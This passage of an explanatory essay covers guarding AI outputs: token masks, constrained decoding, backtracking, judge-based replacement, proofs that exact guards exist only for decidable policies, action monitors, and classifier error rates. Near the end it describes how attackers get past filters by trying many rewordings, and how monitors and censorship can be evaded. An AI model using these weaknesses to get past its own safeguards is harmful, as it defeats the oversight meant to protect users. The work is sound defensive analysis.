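Banning the first token of each phrase is simple but blocks far too much. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, give the example of a model that writes "catatonic" as "cat" and "atonic", where banning "cat" would also block every other word that starts with that token. When they banned 8,000 overused phrases this way, the model's writing quality score fell to 28 out of 100, and its output contained repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages.

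In *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, Koo, Liu and He (2024) solve the problem by combining two automata into a single one that reads tokens. The first reads tokens and outputs their letters, and the second reads those letters and checks the rule. In the "elephant" example, suppose the text so far ends in "ele", which puts the automaton in state 3. The token "phant" would lead through states 4 to 8, so the mask removes it. The mask also removes "phants", which passes through state 8. The token "phan" leads only to state 7, so the model may write it, but then the mask removes every token that starts with "t".

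With eight permitted states and 100,000 tokens, a table of 800,000 entries covers every case, and a programmer can calculate it before the model writes anything. The table depends only on the banned word and the vocabulary, so it works for any network with that vocabulary, even if nobody understands how the network works.

The same technique can make a model follow a required format. Koo and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma models for answers in a set format. Without a mask, the smaller model followed the format in 9% of its responses and the larger one in 65%. With the mask, both models followed it in 100% of their responses.

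*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a more elaborate system, which estimates how likely each token is to lead to text that obeys the rule. Every text the system returns obeys the rule, even if the estimates are wrong, as long as at least one token remains possible at each step.

That condition matters because a mask can leave a model with no valid way to finish. *ChopChop* (2025) describes constrained decoding as checking, after every token, whether some continuation of the text would satisfy the rule. This is easy for a ban on a phrase, because a text that hasn't yet broken the ban can end there. For other rules, the check can require solving the halting problem. For example, a rule might require a reply to consist of a description of a Turing machine followed by n strokes, where the machine halts within n steps. The description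 on its own then has a valid continuation if and only if the machine halts.

### Going back instead of looking ahead

Paech and colleagues let the model finish a banned phrase, then return to the phrase's first token, make that token less likely and let the model choose again. This avoids banning words that only begin the same way, and in their tests it removed all 8,000 phrases without making the writing worse. However, the model has to redo work each time it backtracks, and frequent backtracking cut its speed by 69% to 96%. By default, the method also lets a phrase through if the model chooses the same token again. This is reasonable for a tool that removes clichés, but not for one that has to guarantee a phrase never appears.

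*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of banning words by having models play Taboo in Italian. A player has to describe a target word without using certain related words or, in this experiment, any word with the same stem as one of them. Without being told about the ban, Google's small model Gemma-3-4b produced a valid description for 34.0% of 194 cards. Instructions in the prompt raised this to 91.2%, and a token mask raised it to 98.5%. Almost all the remaining failures under masking were descriptions that gave away the target word itself, which was not masked.

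The experiment also shows how little a ban on words restricts what a model can express, since Taboo requires players to convey an idea without the obvious words for it. The researchers gave the descriptions to a second copy of Gemma. The target was among its ten most likely guesses for 11.3% of the descriptions when the ban was only in the prompt, and for 17.0% when the loop enforced the ban by backtracking. Both rates are low, but enforcing the ban did not make the descriptions less informative. The researchers suggest that enforcement pushed the model towards more precise paraphrases.

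### A judge that replaces bad outputs

A list of phrases can't capture a policy about meaning. Melo and colleagues propose a more general guard, based on the judge function they use to define alignment. The system returns the model's output if the judge approves it, and otherwise returns a stock reply that the judge is known to approve. The judge therefore approves everything the user receives, whatever the model produces.

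The judge also checks the input, which is useful because a reply that is harmless on its own can be harmful in context. If a user asks whether people should settle their arguments with their fists, a judge that checks only the reply will let "Yes" through.

Melo and colleagues note that running the judge takes extra computation and that the stock reply may be less useful than the original. They apply the method only to models that always halt, because otherwise the judge might never receive an output to check. This condition makes sense if an aligned model has to give an acceptable answer to every input. A ban on a sentence doesn't require the model to halt, because W shows nothing until the judge has approved it and so can't break the ban even if L(T,x) runs forever.

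Melo and colleagues accept that writing the judge is the hard part. They compare their proposal to Constitutional Classifiers, a system of trained filters that detect and block potentially harmful outputs. Such filters learn from examples, so they are not guaranteed to judge every new text correctly.

### When a perfect guard exists

Amer and colleagues examine when a single guard can enforce a ban without ever blocking a harmless text. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since a guard can block everything or pass everything. Their report is a version 0.1 preprint dated November 2026, but its main proof is short enough to check by hand.

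They define a generator as an algorithm that takes a prompt and a seed for its random choices and always finishes with an output. The generator is full if every finite text is a possible output for some prompt and seed. A policy is a set B of forbidden texts. A guard is an algorithm that takes a prompt and an output and always answers "block" or "pass". A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their theorem states that a full generator has an exact guard if and only if B is decidable.

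One direction is immediate. If an algorithm decides B, a guard can run that algorithm on each output and block the forbidden ones.

For the other direction, suppose that an exact guard exists. We can use it to decide whether any text w is forbidden:

1. Go through all pairs of a prompt and a seed until the generator outputs w.
2. Give the guard that prompt and w.
3. If the guard answers "block", w is forbidden. If it answers "pass", w is permitted.

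The search in step 1 always finishes because the generator is full. We need the search because the guard only has to be right about outputs that the generator can produce in response to the given prompt. Without it, we might give the guard a prompt and an output that the generator can't produce from it, and the guard's answer could be wrong.

If B is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. As with certifiers, a programmer could correct a finite number of mistakes with a list, and the corrected guard would then decide B. A guard that never passes a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. Randomness doesn't help, because every guard that tosses coins gives the wrong answer on some output with probability at least ½.

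Amer and colleagues also prove that certifying guards is as hard as certifying models. Given a Turing machine, consider a guard that passes a text of n letters if the machine halts within n steps, and blocks it otherwise. If the machine runs forever, the guard blocks every text. If the machine halts, the guard passes every text above a certain length, and some of these are forbidden whenever infinitely many texts are forbidden. Therefore no algorithm can tell, for every guard, whether it passes a forbidden text. This holds even for the ban on "elephant", although the automaton that enforces that ban is easy to prove correct. A developer is better off choosing a guard with such a proof than looking for a way to check arbitrary guards.

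### Theorems, programs and actions

With a full generator, whether an exact guard exists depends only on the policy. One exists for a list of banned phrases and for rules about nested brackets, which are decidable even though checking them takes more memory than a finite automaton has.

No guard can block every false statement of ordinary arithmetic and allow every true one. A guard can do this for statements that involve addition but not multiplication, because an algorithm can decide whether such statements are true.

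When a coding assistant writes a program, a guard can read it before anyone runs it. But by the version of Rice's theorem for actions, no guard can tell for every program whether it would delete a file. A developer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs with a time limit, because the guard can then run each one in isolation up to its limit. Restricting the format of programs doesn't help if they can still carry out any computation.

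A monitor checks each action a running program is about to take, and either allows the action or stops the program. If the policy forbids deleting files, the monitor stops the program when the next action is a deletion. Unlike a guard that checks the program's text, the monitor prevents every deletion and never stops a program that doesn't attempt one, even though nobody could have predicted which programs would. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden.

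To block every forbidden action, a monitor needs a complete list of them and must detect each one in time to stop it. For example, a monitor that only looks for deletions would let a program destroy a file by overwriting it with zeros. Monitoring also doesn't help if the harm lies in a text that the program gives to someone else, because the monitor must then determine whether the text is harmful before it arrives, which is the guard's original problem. If someone runs that text as a program on another computer, a monitor there can stop the harmful action.

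If no output can be longer than n letters, only finitely many outputs are forbidden, so every policy has an exact guard, which could simply be a list of the forbidden texts. However, when the policy without a length limit is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any text was forbidden by producing the guard for its length and running it. Knowing that an exact guard exists for a capped chatbot therefore doesn't much help a developer who doesn't know which texts to list.

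### Sentences that advocate violence

Before any of this applies to "advocates violence", someone has to turn the phrase into a definite set of texts. The texts that a trained classifier rejects are one such set. If the classifier always gives the same result for the same text, the set is decidable, because running the classifier shows whether a text belongs to it. A guard can therefore guarantee that users never see a text in that set.

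Mathematics can't settle whether the classifier rejects the right texts. "People should settle their arguments with their fists" advocates violence in an advice column, but perhaps not when a character in a novel says it or a historian quotes it. The classifier has to accept or reject the text in each case.

The halting problem can matter again if the policy concerns the effects of a text. Amer and colleagues imagine a recipient who carries out any program in a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. No algorithm can decide which messages would lead this recipient to do something harmful. People are not like this recipient, and Amer and colleagues say that their result is not a theorem about persuasion. With people, the problem is that nobody knows how a given reader will react.

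A classifier's errors have to be measured, and a low error rate can mean different things to the developer and the user. Suppose that one output in 10,000 advocates violence, and that a classifier misses 1% of those and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million outputs, 100 advocate violence. The classifier blocks 99 of them and passes one, but it also blocks about 5,000 harmless outputs, so about 98% of the outputs it blocks are harmless.

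Lowering the threshold for rejection would catch more violent texts, but it would also block more permitted ones, which can do harm too. A guard that rejects every mention of a weapon might block advice to someone whose partner has threatened them with one. Amer and colleagues argue that developers can't assume blocking a permitted text is harmless, because the text may contain a warning or a remedy that somebody needs.

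Even an undecidable policy can have a guard that rarely makes mistakes in ordinary use. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of texts has nearly all of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. The difficulty is again knowing which texts in the set are permitted.

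Attackers look for the texts that the guard gets wrong, so their inputs don't follow that distribution. If each rewording of a request independently has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier above, an attacker who tries 200 rewordings has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. According to Amer and colleagues, the average cost per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the proportion of uses that come from attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum cost of each such output. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, σ is 20% and λ is $1 million, the average cost is at least $20 per use, however well the guard works for everyone else.

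Amer and colleagues report two other results that limit what guards can do. By their account, Glukhov and colleagues (2024) showed that censoring outputs of limited length can fail if recipients can decode what they receive, and Ball and colleagues (2026) showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists.

Amer and colleagues therefore advise against requiring that a system never produce a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the distribution of use it applies to, and the adversary the guard must withstand. For violence, a company might promise that, in ordinary conversations, its guard will miss at most one in 1,000 of the replies a panel of reviewers would reject, and at most one in 100 when an attacker can send 500 prompts a day. A separate promise could limit how many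 harmless replies the guard blocks. The company can still promise an error rate of zero for one exact sentence.
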